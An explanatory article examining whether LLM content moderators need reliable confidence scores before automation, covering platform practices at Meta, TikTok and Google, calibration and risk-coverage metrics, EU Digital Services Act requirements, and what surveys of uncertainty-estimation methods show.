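# Uncertainty Quantification as a Precondition for LLM Content Moderation

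## How LLMs moderate content and what a confidence score means

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, message, image or advertisement breaks a platform's rules, and what to do with it if it does. For years platforms used human reviewers and classifiers, which are small machine-learning models that learn from labelled examples to tell forbidden content from allowed content. Several large companies have now added large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM moderator is an LLM that takes a written policy and a post and judges whether the post breaks the policy.

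LLM moderators make two kinds of mistakes: false alarms, which flag harmless content, and misses, which let harmful content through. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces running such a system to choosing, billions of times a day, whether to trust the model's judgment or send the item to a person. To choose well, the platform needs an estimate of how likely each judgment is to be wrong. Methods that produce these estimates are called uncertainty quantification (UQ), and many researchers believe a model should decide alone only where the estimate is reliable.

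### One post through the pipeline

Someone who writes "The rats are back on our street" under a photograph may mean rodents or the family that has just moved in.

The comment first goes through a filter that costs less to run than an LLM. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that running an LLM over every post is often too slow and expensive for a large platform, so engineers keep it for the grey areas that smaller models handle badly, such as sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the company's own products. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and an internal LLM moderator named Safety Reasoner then judges it. OpenAI wants these classifiers to have high recall, meaning that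 they should pass on nearly everything that might matter, even if they also pass on a good deal that doesn't. Content that the filter misses never reaches the LLM, so the LLM's confidence scores don't cover it.

The word "rats" is enough to send the comment to the LLM moderator, whose prompt contains the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for a model that outside developers can run themselves, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates and what does not, and a few short examples near the boundary. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best (a token is a word or a piece of one). The comment follows as a separate message. The model then returns either a single digit (1 for a violation, 0 for none) or a longer record with the rule it applied, a short rationale and, in the guide's sample, a confidence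 of "high". To learn how often "high" confidence decisions are wrong, somebody has to check them against cases whose right answers are known.

A traditional classifier learns a policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so it must be retrained when a rule changes. With an LLM moderator, staff can edit the prompt instead. This flexibility requires a lot of compute. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The company also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning model on content classification.

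The platform can now leave the comment up, remove it, or escalate it, which means sending it to a human reviewer instead of acting on the model's decision. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes a rule for making this choice. Automated systems check content before it appears, and it goes live if they find no violation. They pass possible violations to a safety team, or remove them at once where there is "a high degree of confidence" that the content breaks the rules. TikTok applies automatic removal to the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. The comment about rats would presumably go to a human reviewer.

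### Which companies do this

In its April 2026 filing, TikTok says it is "starting to use" LLMs and lists them alongside keyword lists, computer vision and systems that match near-copies of known material. The confidence rule therefore covers TikTok's automation as a whole, and TikTok does not say in the filing what share of the decisions LLMs make.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had begun testing LLMs trained on its Community Standards and was already using them to remove items from human review queues when "highly confident" that the items broke no rule. If that judgment is wrong, a violation is missed, and no reviewer sees it unless something else brings the post back. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions,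 including final appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement mentions only "advanced AI systems", but the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) calls the system LLM-based. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had confidential access to the system. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits LLMs with a fall in adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

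*Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a Decoder article relaying Financial Times reporting, says that LLMs have replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests and that the company wants to pass 90% for some types of content. Employees complained that the systems removed harmless posts and had too little oversight. Meta answers that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta repeated this claim in November 2026, when staff told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta's figures are averages from its own tests, so they can be correct while the employees are also correct about particular languages or kinds of post.

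Google uses its Gemini models to enforce its advertising policies. Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2025 says the company blocked over 99% of violating ads before they ran and cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80%. Sharma's post on the company's Japanese blog, *Google Ads Safety Report 2025 年版のハイライト*, says the models consider an account's age, behaviour and campaign patterns as well as comparing text with a rule. OpenAI mostly moderates what its own models produce. For images and its video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones as they are generated. These four companies are probably not the only ones, since the Oversight Board says that other technology companies are moving the same way.

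Meta puts its "enforcement precision" for the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook, which implies that roughly nine in a hundred enforcement actions were taken against content that broke no rule. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of enforcement actions and the second is a share of all content posted, nearly all of which is harmless and never acted on. Both cover all of Meta's enforcement, human and automated. Because they are averages, neither shows whether a particular decision, such as one about the rats comment, is wrong.

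### General-purpose LLMs and guard models

An LLM moderator can be a general-purpose LLM with a policy in its prompt, or a guard model, which its developers have trained specifically to label content safe or unsafe. Guard models include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In its guide, OpenAI contrasts gpt-oss-safeguard, which follows whatever policy the developer supplies, with guard models that have built-in definitions of "unsafe", such as Llama Guard. But Kath and colleagues report that operators can also give Llama Guard a new policy in the prompt, so the difference is smaller than OpenAI suggests.

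Neither guard models nor general-purpose LLMs perform better on every test. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations found. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger guard model an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation test set that OpenAI released in 2022, compared with 79.8% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scores higher, with 81.0% against the guard model's 79.3%. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose LLMs and four guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content when it fell outside the categories their documentation covers.

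The division between general-purpose models and guard models is even less clear in practice. The Decoder reports that Meta first used Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Both are general-purpose models, but The Decoder also reports that they were trained on past decisions by human reviewers, which makes them somewhat like guard models.

### Calibration and error ranking

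A confidence score estimates how likely a single moderation decision is to be right, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It may come from the model's internal probabilities, or the model may output it as part of its answer. The score refers to the decision, not the harm, so a model that leaves a holiday photo up with a confidence of 0.98 has detected almost no sign of a violation.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct decisions. A moderator is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of its decisions with confidence *p* is correct. Suppose a moderator judges ten comments with a confidence of 0.9 each, and seven of its decisions are right. Nine should have been right, so the moderator is overconfident by 0.2. Calibration is a property of many decisions together, so a single decision cannot be well or badly calibrated.

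The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts decisions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of decisions and *n_b* is the number in group *b*. All ten of the invented moderator's decisions are in one group, so its ECE is 0.2.

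A second hypothetical moderator judges the same ten comments and also gets seven right. It gives the seven correct decisions a confidence of 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.92. Its average confidence is 0.969 and its accuracy is 0.7, so its ECE is about 0.27 with all ten decisions in one group. ECE depends somewhat on how the tester groups the decisions, and putting the 0.99s and 0.92s in separate groups raises it to 0.28. By this measure the second moderator is worse than the first. But it is much more useful to a platform with time to review three comments, because the three decisions with the lowest scores are exactly the three errors. The first moderator's scores are all equal, so they don't help the reviewer choose which comments to check.

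The second moderator has good error ranking, meaning its wrong decisions get lower scores than its right ones. A moderator can have good error ranking without good calibration, or the reverse. If engineers relabelled every 0.9 from the first moderator as 0.7, its ECE would drop to zero, but its scores would still be useless for choosing what to review.

When the platform escalates every item below a confidence threshold to human review, coverage is the share of items the model decides without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. With a threshold of 0.95, the second moderator has 70% coverage and zero selective risk. The first can reach 70% coverage only if the platform picks three comments at random for review, and its expected selective risk stays at 30%.

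Thresholds change, so researchers also want a measure that does not depend on one. They order the decisions from most to least confident, compute the selective risk for the top one, the top two and so on down to all of them, and plot risk against coverage. The area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC) is in effect the average of those error rates, and lower is better. For the second moderator, the first seven rates are zero and the last three are 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives an AURC of about 0.065. This is the lowest AURC possible for a model with three errors in ten decisions, because the ranking is perfect. For the first moderator, every rate is 0.3 in expectation, and so is the AURC. AURC depends on both how many errors a model makes and how well it ranks them, so comparing two models on AURC alone can be misleading.

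Real models also rank differently on ECE and AURC. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE, 0.127, against 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma has a much better AURC, 0.082 against 0.246, partly because it is right more often (83% of the time against 68%). Someone choosing a moderator by calibration alone would pick OLMo, which misses 54% of the harmful items.

### Doubt in the case and doubt in the model

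A low score can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, and the score alone does not distinguish them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when the comment about rats, read without its photograph, could mean either thing. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, as when "rats" is local slang for a group of people and the training data never included that usage. More training data would in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

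Bachar and colleagues use the distinction to route cases. Their LLM moderator can answer "yes" or "no", or it can answer that the evidence or the policy's definition is inconclusive. They class missing evidence, such as an absent transcript or an unclear video frame, as aleatoric and send it to senior reviewers. They class gaps in the policy as epistemic, and these lead to a policy update or retraining.

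Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty, and these categories show why. The doubt about the comment might have vanished if the pipeline had passed the photograph under it to the model, so it is odd to call that doubt a feature of the case. If the policy forbids comparing ethnic groups to animals but doesn't mention newcomers to a street, no amount of training would teach the model a rule that nobody has written, so "epistemic" is an awkward label too. The routing rule doesn't need the labels, since it depends on whether a reviewer can settle the doubt by opening the photograph or the policy team has to decide whether newcomers count.

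## Why an error estimate is demanded before automation

One reason to require an error estimate before automation is that platforms make so many moderation decisions that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. In an article on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman report that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. If only 1% of the comment removals were mistakes, YouTube would have wrongly deleted 11.6 million comments, or about 129,000 a day. LLM moderators may well make mistakes more often. The models Bachar and colleagues tested were wrong on 10–20% of 1,500 items, though error rates on a test set don't carry over directly to a platform's traffic.

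False alarms and misses also hurt different people. If "The rats are back on our street" is about rodents, removing it silences someone with a pest problem, but if it is about the new family, leaving it up exposes them to abuse. Making a moderator stricter usually reduces misses and increases false alarms. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, treats the balance as a choice between two values, healthier conversation and freer expression. An average error rate doesn't show how the platform made that choice or who bears the errors. Huang gives the example of a system with 99.99% accuracy whose few mistakes fall mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities. Bachar and colleagues estimate the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose over it, which also leaves out harm to anyone who was never a customer.

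A platform can restore a wrongly removed comment after an appeal, but it cannot undo the harm to the victim of an attack that began with a threat the moderator missed. Missed violations are also less likely to be discovered, because a person whose forbidden post stays up has no reason to complain.

Human reviewers can't check everything. Huang puts the average review at 10 to 30 seconds per item. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer gets through 1,440 comments in an eight-hour day, so checking YouTube's removed comments alone would take about 9,000 people working seven days a week. That figure excludes videos and the comments YouTube left up. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's worldwide moderation workforce at 15,000 in early 2024. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to software, and expect reviewers with heavier workloads to approve more of the system's decisions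 without checking them.

If a model makes too many mistakes for people to catch by checking everything, and some of those mistakes are permanent, a platform needs to know where the model is likely to fail before letting it act alone. Bachar and colleagues write that LLM moderation in production "critically depends on trustworthy confidence estimates", and they cite recent surveys that treat uncertainty as a central obstacle to deployment. Platforms can hardly refuse automation altogether any more. In 2020, the digital-rights group EFF asked platforms to make their pandemic-era automation temporary; six years later, it describes automated moderation as a permanent feature of online speech.

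### High-stakes decisions

A moderation decision is high-stakes if one mistake can cause serious harm that a later correction would not repair. Content about threats, self-harm or child safety can make a decision high-stakes, and so can the platform's action, such as banning an account or reporting someone to the police. The same post may therefore lead to a low-stakes decision, such as hiding it for an hour while someone checks, or a high-stakes one, such as permanently closing the writer's account. Griffin and Stallman want platforms to review account removals more thoroughly than hidden comments, because losing an account can damage a person's income and reputation and cause distress.

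Police referral is the most serious action on this list. Article 18 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime against someone's life or safety. The legal test is "suspicion", so the law allows some false alarms. Article 20 gives users a right to complain about removals, suspensions, account closures and lost payments, but its list doesn't include police referrals, which are the hardest action for a platform to take back.

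The "Napalm Girl" photograph shows a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack during the Vietnam War. As Huang recounts, Facebook removed it under its ban on child nudity, drew heavy media criticism, and later restored it because of its journalistic and historical importance. The case is older than LLM moderators, but a model with the same rule in its prompt could easily make the same mistake. Facebook could correct its mistake by restoring the photograph, but the harm would have been much harder to repair if it had reported the people who shared it to the police as suspected abusers.

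### What the law and the Santa Clara Principles require

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to publish, at least once a year, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The reports cover moderation that has already taken place, so a platform can deploy an LLM moderator and publish its error rate months later.

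Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that "accuracy" is too vague a term for this purpose. Taken literally, it means the share of all decisions that are right, which is misleading when violations are rare. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a moderator that leaves everything up is 99.9% accurate and misses every violation. The law also didn't specify which posts a platform should test its system on, or whose judgment should count as correct.

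The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addresses part of this objection. Platforms must now use a template to report accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violations that the system found) separately for each type of moderation system. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. These figures are more informative than Meta's single precision figure for all enforcement on Facebook. The largest platforms first had to use the template for July to December 2025, and their reports for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August.

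The template lets each platform choose its test posts and its standard of correctness, as long as the platform describes its method. It also requires platforms to report recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the violations that the system left up, so platforms cannot calculate it from removed posts alone. Neither Article 15 nor the template's instructions on accuracy sets a minimum level, so a platform whose system finds 40% of violations can meet the reporting duty by reporting that figure.

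A company can publish an error rate that nobody outside it has checked. According to Zornetta (2026), critics have long dismissed transparency reports as public relations. Article 37 of the DSA requires audits, which Zornetta considers one of the law's most significant answers to figures that outsiders can't verify.

Articles 15, 17 and 20 do not prohibit an LLM moderator from removing a post with no person involved. Article 17 requires the platform to give the user its reasons and disclose any automation used in the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

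Griffin and Stallman argue that this doesn't require a person to look at each complaint, as most readers would assume. They point to Recital 58, an explanatory passage in the DSA's preamble, where the phrase "subject to human review" applies to complaint-handling systems and not to individual complaints. Staff could then supervise the system as a whole, for example by having policy experts examine representative samples of its decisions. Their practical case is good, since a hurried check by an overworked reviewer does little to protect users. Their legal case seems weaker, because the article itself refers to "decisions", and in EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. If Griffin and Stallman are right, an LLM could answer most appeals too, and platforms would also need to know the appeal system's error rate.

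The Santa Clara Principles come closer to setting a precondition. Civil-society groups, including EFF, first published them in 2018 and revised them in 2020 and 2021. Under the current version, companies should automate removals and account suspensions only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". They should also publish their automated systems' success rates, including how these differ by language and type of content, and every appeal should go to a person who took no part in the first decision. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Meta and Google, have endorsed the principles since 2018, but the principles are voluntary and were not intended as a model for legislation.

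The Santa Clara Principles and Bachar and colleagues call for different kinds of evidence before automation, because they use "confidence" in different senses. In the Principles, it means a company's confidence in its process as a whole, while Bachar and colleagues use it for a number attached to each decision.

### An audited error rate and a score for each item

Suppose an LLM moderator judges 100,000 posts a day in one category of content, and human experts who check a random sample find that 4% of its decisions are wrong. If the platform can tolerate a 4% error rate, it can automate the whole category without knowing which 4,000 decisions are wrong. If it can tolerate only 1%, it shouldn't automate the whole category. Automating a random half of the posts wouldn't help, because the error rate in that half would still be about 4%.

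If each post has a confidence score, the platform may be able to automate part of the category. Suppose the 20,000 decisions with the lowest scores include 3,400 of the 4,000 mistakes. The platform sends those 20,000 posts to reviewers and automates the other 80,000, which contain the remaining 600 mistakes. Coverage is then 80% and selective risk is 0.75%, which is within the limit.

The platform can only know that the figure is 0.75% by checking a sample of the decisions above the threshold, so it still needs an audit even with a score. The score lets the platform pick out a set of posts that might pass an audit when the whole category would fail.

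A platform can also automate part of its work without any scores, by dividing posts into groups and auditing each group. TikTok partly does this when it reserves automatic removal for clear-cut violations such as nudity. A platform might automate moderation of spam in all languages, but of hate speech only in the languages where its moderator does well. But such groups are coarse. "Hate speech in English" includes both explicit slurs and the comment about rats, and separating them requires a measure that differs from post to post.

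The claim that automation requires error estimates combines two claims. The stronger is that a platform needs an audited error rate, broken down by type of error, because without it the platform can't tell whether its LLM moderator is better or worse than the reviewers it replaces. The other, that a platform also needs a score for each item, is true only when a category as a whole is too error-prone to automate and the platform wants to automate some of it anyway. That is probably the case for most contextual rules, such as those on harassment and hate speech, but not for spam.

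Nobody asks human reviewers for a confidence score before they remove a post, which is a fair argument against demanding scores everywhere. It is less persuasive against the audit, because platforms audit people too. Huang reports that Facebook has used a separate panel of three reviewers to check the decisions of its first-line moderators. A model's error about a slang word can also affect every post on the platform that uses the word, not just the posts in one reviewer's queue.

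A low average error rate may not be enough for high-stakes decisions. If a platform closes 100,000 accounts and gets 0.5% wrong, 500 people lose their accounts by mistake. Griffin and Stallman propose that anyone who completely loses access to a platform should be able to appeal to a human representative, perhaps with exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. Their rule depends on the penalty, so it would apply however confident the model was.

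### Legitimacy as an alternative to accuracy

Huang thinks the debate puts too much weight on accuracy. Researchers measure a moderator's errors against human labels, but people reasonably disagree about hard cases, so it is unclear whose label should count. Justices dissented in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024. Huang argues that a platform could achieve perfect accuracy only by imposing one set of values on users from many cultures, which would be worse than living with disagreement.

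In Huang's view, platforms should aim for legitimacy, meaning that users have good reason to accept their decisions. Easy cases need correct, fast and transparent decisions, while hard cases need a good explanation and a real chance for the user to contest the decision. Huang keeps accuracy as a goal but broadens it to cover the whole system, including whether decisions are consistent and predictable and whether errors fall fairly across groups.

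This objection is more serious for confidence scores than for other tools, because a probability of error makes sense only if there is a correct answer. Huang describes a case in which Facebook removed a comment calling another user a "cowardly bot" because it treated "cowardly" as a claim about the user's character. The Oversight Board found that the removal followed Facebook's rules but overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's own values and with international human rights law. An LLM moderator with that rule in its prompt could have applied it correctly and removed the comment with very high confidence, and the Board would still have reversed the decision. The napalm photograph raises the same difficulty, since it does show a naked child.

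Huang also offers the best reply, which is to use confidence scores to find the hard cases. If the model is very uncertain about a post, the post is probably hard, and the platform can send it to someone who can look into the context, explain the decision and listen to the user. During a crisis, managers can change the confidence threshold so that more posts go to people. For this purpose, ranking posts correctly by difficulty matters more than having scores that match the model's actual error rate.

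The reply is convincing for posts like the one about rats, where the model has a reason to be unsure. It is less convincing for the "cowardly bot" comment, where the rule was clear but was itself the problem. To catch such cases, a platform needs other reasons to escalate, such as a user's appeal or the post's newsworthiness. Huang suggests, partly because it would save money, that LLMs could screen only the posts that users have appealed or that an older classifier has marked as uncertain.

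Escalation also has to lead to a proper review. A reviewer with 20 seconds per post can't research a photograph's history or write an explanation its owner would accept, which is why Huang would give the hardest cases to trained experts. Experts are few and slow, so a platform that escalates too many posts will lose the benefit Huang hopes for, even if its model correctly identifies every hard case.

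## What the surveys of uncertainty methods establish

Researchers have spent years trying to predict which answers an LLM will get wrong, but mostly outside moderation. They have focused mainly on hallucination, where a model states something false in fluent, confident language. Three surveys review this work. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei et al., 2024) covers the widest range of uses, from chatbots to robots. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) sorts methods by the source of the uncertainty and by how much computing they need. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu et al., 2025) covers only methods that need no extra data and no changes to the model, and tests twelve of them.

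All three surveys start from the problem that older ways of measuring a neural network's uncertainty require too much computation for models with many billions of parameters. Those methods train several copies of the network, or run it many times with parts switched off, and compare the results. Methods for LLMs instead mostly use what the model already produces: its token probabilities, its statements about its confidence, or the differences between its repeated answers.

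### How the surveys sort the methods

| | Shorinwa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Estimation methods, calibration, datasets and applications | Estimation methods, confidence, evaluation and applications | Methods that work while the model answers; calibration left out |
| Classification | Token probabilities; verbalized confidence; similarity of meaning between answers; the model's internal workings | Doubt in the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the prediction, crossed with computing cost | Verbalized confidence; token probabilities and internal states; consistency between answers; clusters of answers with the same meaning |
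| Own experiments | None | None | Twelve methods, one model, five datasets |
| Tasks covered | Question answering, hallucination detection, fact-checking, robotics | Question answering, reasoning, robotics, transport, healthcare | Question answering, including maths problems |
| Open problems named | Consistent answers can be false; confident tokens can be false; interactive agents; links to interpretability; benchmarks | Cost; explaining where doubt comes from; mixing text with images; agents and long reasoning; evaluation | A benchmark built for uncertainty; long answers |

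Surveys can classify the same method quite differently. To compute semantic entropy, an engineer has the model answer a question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Xia and colleagues classify it under clusters of meaning. Liu and colleagues list it as a measure of prediction uncertainty that needs several generations and a second model. Shorinwa and colleagues introduce it among the token-probability methods, then cite the same work again under similarity of meaning.

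Liu and colleagues' classification is the most useful for someone paying for the system, because it shows what each method costs to run. Of the 35 entries in their overview, 22 need the model to generate several answers per item, six need fine-tuning, and only seven work from a single generation. All seven need access to token probabilities, which Liu and colleagues class as "white-box" access. The requirement is less strict than that label suggests, since Bachar and colleagues obtained token probabilities from commercial GPT and Gemini models without seeing inside them.

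Liu and colleagues estimate that methods that sample several answers cost $12,000 per million queries for the largest models. At that rate, a billion decisions a day would cost $12 million a day. They cite a gain in error ranking of at most 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They suggest computing a cheap score for every output and sampling repeatedly only for high-risk ones, which they think could keep 90% of the performance at 10% of the cost. This approach would suit a moderation queue, but the 90% and 10% figures are projections, and they report no test of them.

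### Twelve methods on five datasets

Xia and colleagues ran their tests on LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. For each question, the model gave one final answer with very little randomness, then 20 more with much more randomness for the methods that compare answers. They scored each method by AUROC and AUARC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUARC averages accuracy instead of error rates, so it equals one minus the AURC, and higher is better. Of the two hypothetical moderators that each got seven of ten comments right, the one with the perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and an AUARC of about 0.935. The one whose scores are all equal has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUARC of 0.7.

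Six of the methods come up repeatedly in the results:

- **Second-round confidence**: the model answers, and the tester then asks how confident it is.
- **P(true)**: the tester asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability it gives to "True".
- **Perplexity**: how improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer, on average.
- **INSIDE**: a measure of how far the model's internal states differ between repeated answers.
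- **Entailment agreement**: a second model judges whether the repeated answers imply one another.
- **Semantic entropy**: the method described above, which also has a "discrete" version that counts answers instead of using their probabilities.

| Dataset | Questions | Best methods | Worst methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice, on common misconceptions | Second-round confidence | Perplexity and INSIDE, close to guessing |
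| SciQ | Multiple choice, on science | Most methods about equal | Perplexity, close to guessing |
| TriviaQA | Free-form trivia | Entailment agreement (AUROC); discrete semantic entropy (AUARC) | Second-round confidence and perplexity |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | Entailment agreement and both kinds of semantic entropy | INSIDE, worse than guessing |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, very hard for models of 2024 | Second-round confidence and P(true) (AUROC); length-normalized entropy, another token-probability score (AUARC) | Entailment agreement and discrete semantic entropy, no gain from rejecting answers |

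No method performs best on all five datasets. Second-round confidence ranks first on TruthfulQA but near the bottom on TriviaQA, while entailment agreement works extremely well on maths problems but doesn't help on SimpleQA. Xia and colleagues think the methods that compare meanings do well on free-form questions because they ignore differences in wording. This advantage disappears when the model knows very little about the subject, as on SimpleQA.

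The choice of method would matter a great deal in a review queue. On GSM8K, when answers were ranked by entailment agreement or semantic entropy, the most confident fifth were all correct. On SciQ, where the model was right about 95% of the time, rejecting the least confident answers by perplexity immediately lowered the accuracy of the rest. A platform that used such a score to decide which posts to escalate would send reviewers mostly correct decisions and leave a higher share of errors among the decisions it automated.

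These results come from one small model, so the methods could rank differently on another. Xia and colleagues used the same model to judge whether answers were correct, and some of the recorded errors may be grading mistakes. They tested error ranking but not calibration, so a method that did well might still be badly overconfident.

A shared benchmark would make such results easier to check. The best-known attempt is LM-Polygraph, which Fadeeva and colleagues presented in 2023 as a system for estimating uncertainty in language models, and which Vashurin and colleagues later used to benchmark the methods. Liu and colleagues call it a comprehensive uncertainty benchmark. Shorinwa and colleagues cite it as an attempt to standardize evaluation around selective classification and generation, where a model may decline to answer. Declining to answer is close to what a platform does when it escalates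 a post. But Shorinwa and colleagues also write that no benchmark in the field is widely accepted, and Xia and colleagues complain that researchers still rely on datasets built to test models' knowledge. Those datasets contain few ambiguous questions, but posts like the one about rats are often ambiguous.

### How often moderation comes up

The three surveys say almost nothing about moderation. Liu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues don't discuss it, or toxicity, in their main text. Shorinwa and colleagues give it one sentence in 35 pages, reporting that guard models are often notably miscalibrated when users try to trick an LLM into breaking its rules. The words "content moderation" appear in their survey only in the title of the study they cite for this finding.

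After describing the growing use of LLM-based moderation systems, Bachar and colleagues write that recent surveys highlight uncertainty quantification as "a central challenge for deploying such systems reliably at scale". The survey they cite, by Shorinwa and colleagues, is about LLMs in general. Shorinwa and colleagues call reliable confidence estimates crucial to deploying LLMs safely, and their main examples are hallucinated facts and robots that need help. They don't examine moderation systems or the volume of decisions these handle.

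The claim may still be true, since there is no obvious reason why an LLM moderator would be exempt from a general problem with LLMs. But Bachar and colleagues inferred it from the survey, which doesn't report it as a finding. For someone deciding whether to approve a deployment, the survey is therefore not a second, independent source for the view that moderation needs uncertainty estimates. The guard-model study behind that single sentence is much more direct evidence.

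Bachar and colleagues also cite the survey, along with another paper, as having shown that no single uncertainty metric is reliable across tasks and models. Shorinwa and colleagues ran no tests that could show this, but they do report studies with differing results. In one, verbalized confidence is better calibrated than raw token probabilities, and in another, methods based on token probabilities generally perform better. Xia and colleagues' experiments support the claim more strongly, at least across tasks.

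Moderation researchers draw on uncertainty research about factual questions. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware moderation, cites the study that introduced semantic entropy and an early study that taught a model to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. Hu cites work on reducing hallucinations by letting the model abstain. Whether these methods suit moderation depends on how similar policy decisions are to factual questions.

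### What carries over to a yes/no decision

A policy decision is like a multiple-choice question with two options, so many of the problems in the surveys don't arise. A moderator that returns a single digit doesn't need the corrections that Shorinwa and colleagues describe for long answers, whose total probability shrinks with every added word, or the methods they describe for splitting an answer into separate claims.

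A platform doesn't need a second model to group the moderation model's answers by meaning, because there are only two possible meanings. It can calculate discrete semantic entropy by counting how many runs give each answer. If the model answers without reasoning first, these counts only roughly estimate its label-token probability, which is available from a single run. For example, if the model gives "violation" a probability of 95%, twenty random answers will all be "violation" about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and the remaining doubt won't appear in the sample. The platform would have paid for 20 runs to get a less precise number. Repeated runs make more sense when the model reasons before it answers, because it may reason differently each time and reach a different decision.

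The most encouraging finding for moderation is that the probabilities a model gave to the options of multiple-choice and true/false questions were well calibrated, and more so in larger models. Shorinwa and colleagues report this result from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, but they also warn that fine-tuning a model on human feedback, a usual step in making a chatbot, generally worsens calibration. A platform that moderates with a chatbot model therefore can't assume the 2022 result holds.

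Xia and colleagues found that perplexity did no better than guessing on both multiple-choice datasets, but this may reflect the wording of the answers more than the choice of option. Perplexity pools the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including any that merely introduce or repeat the chosen option. When the whole answer is one token, perplexity ranks decisions exactly as the label-token probability does. Only a test on single-token answers would show whether the poor results are evidence against token probabilities.

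Shorinwa and colleagues report that LLMs' verbalized confidence lies mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. This weakness probably carries over in full to content moderation. If an LLM moderator only outputs 80, 85, 90, 95 or 100, thousands of posts share each score, and the platform can't choose a threshold that escalates, say, exactly the 3% of posts its reviewers have time for. Larger models are still overconfident, though less so. Calibration is also worse in languages with little training data, such as Hindi and Amharic.

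Shorinwa and colleagues also warn that a model can be consistently wrong. When they asked GPT-4 what happened to Google in June 2007, it answered that the company announced Android, and it gave the same answer when they repeated the question. Google actually announced Android that November. A moderation model that hasn't learned the slang meaning of "rats" may likewise call the comment harmless in all 20 runs. Neither the agreement between its answers nor a high label-token probability would reveal this gap.

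The standard measures of success carry over less well, because AUROC treats all errors alike and most posts are harmless. Suppose a moderation model correctly passes 950 harmless posts with high confidence and flags another 50 with lower confidence, 25 of them wrongly. Among the flagged posts, its confidence scores are random. The AUROC is still about 0.987, because almost every correct decision is an easy harmless post that ranks above every error. Yet the confidence scores are useless for deciding which of the 50 posts to remove without review. A trivia test has no comparable group of easy cases, so a platform should compute AUROC separately for the posts its model flags and the posts it passes.

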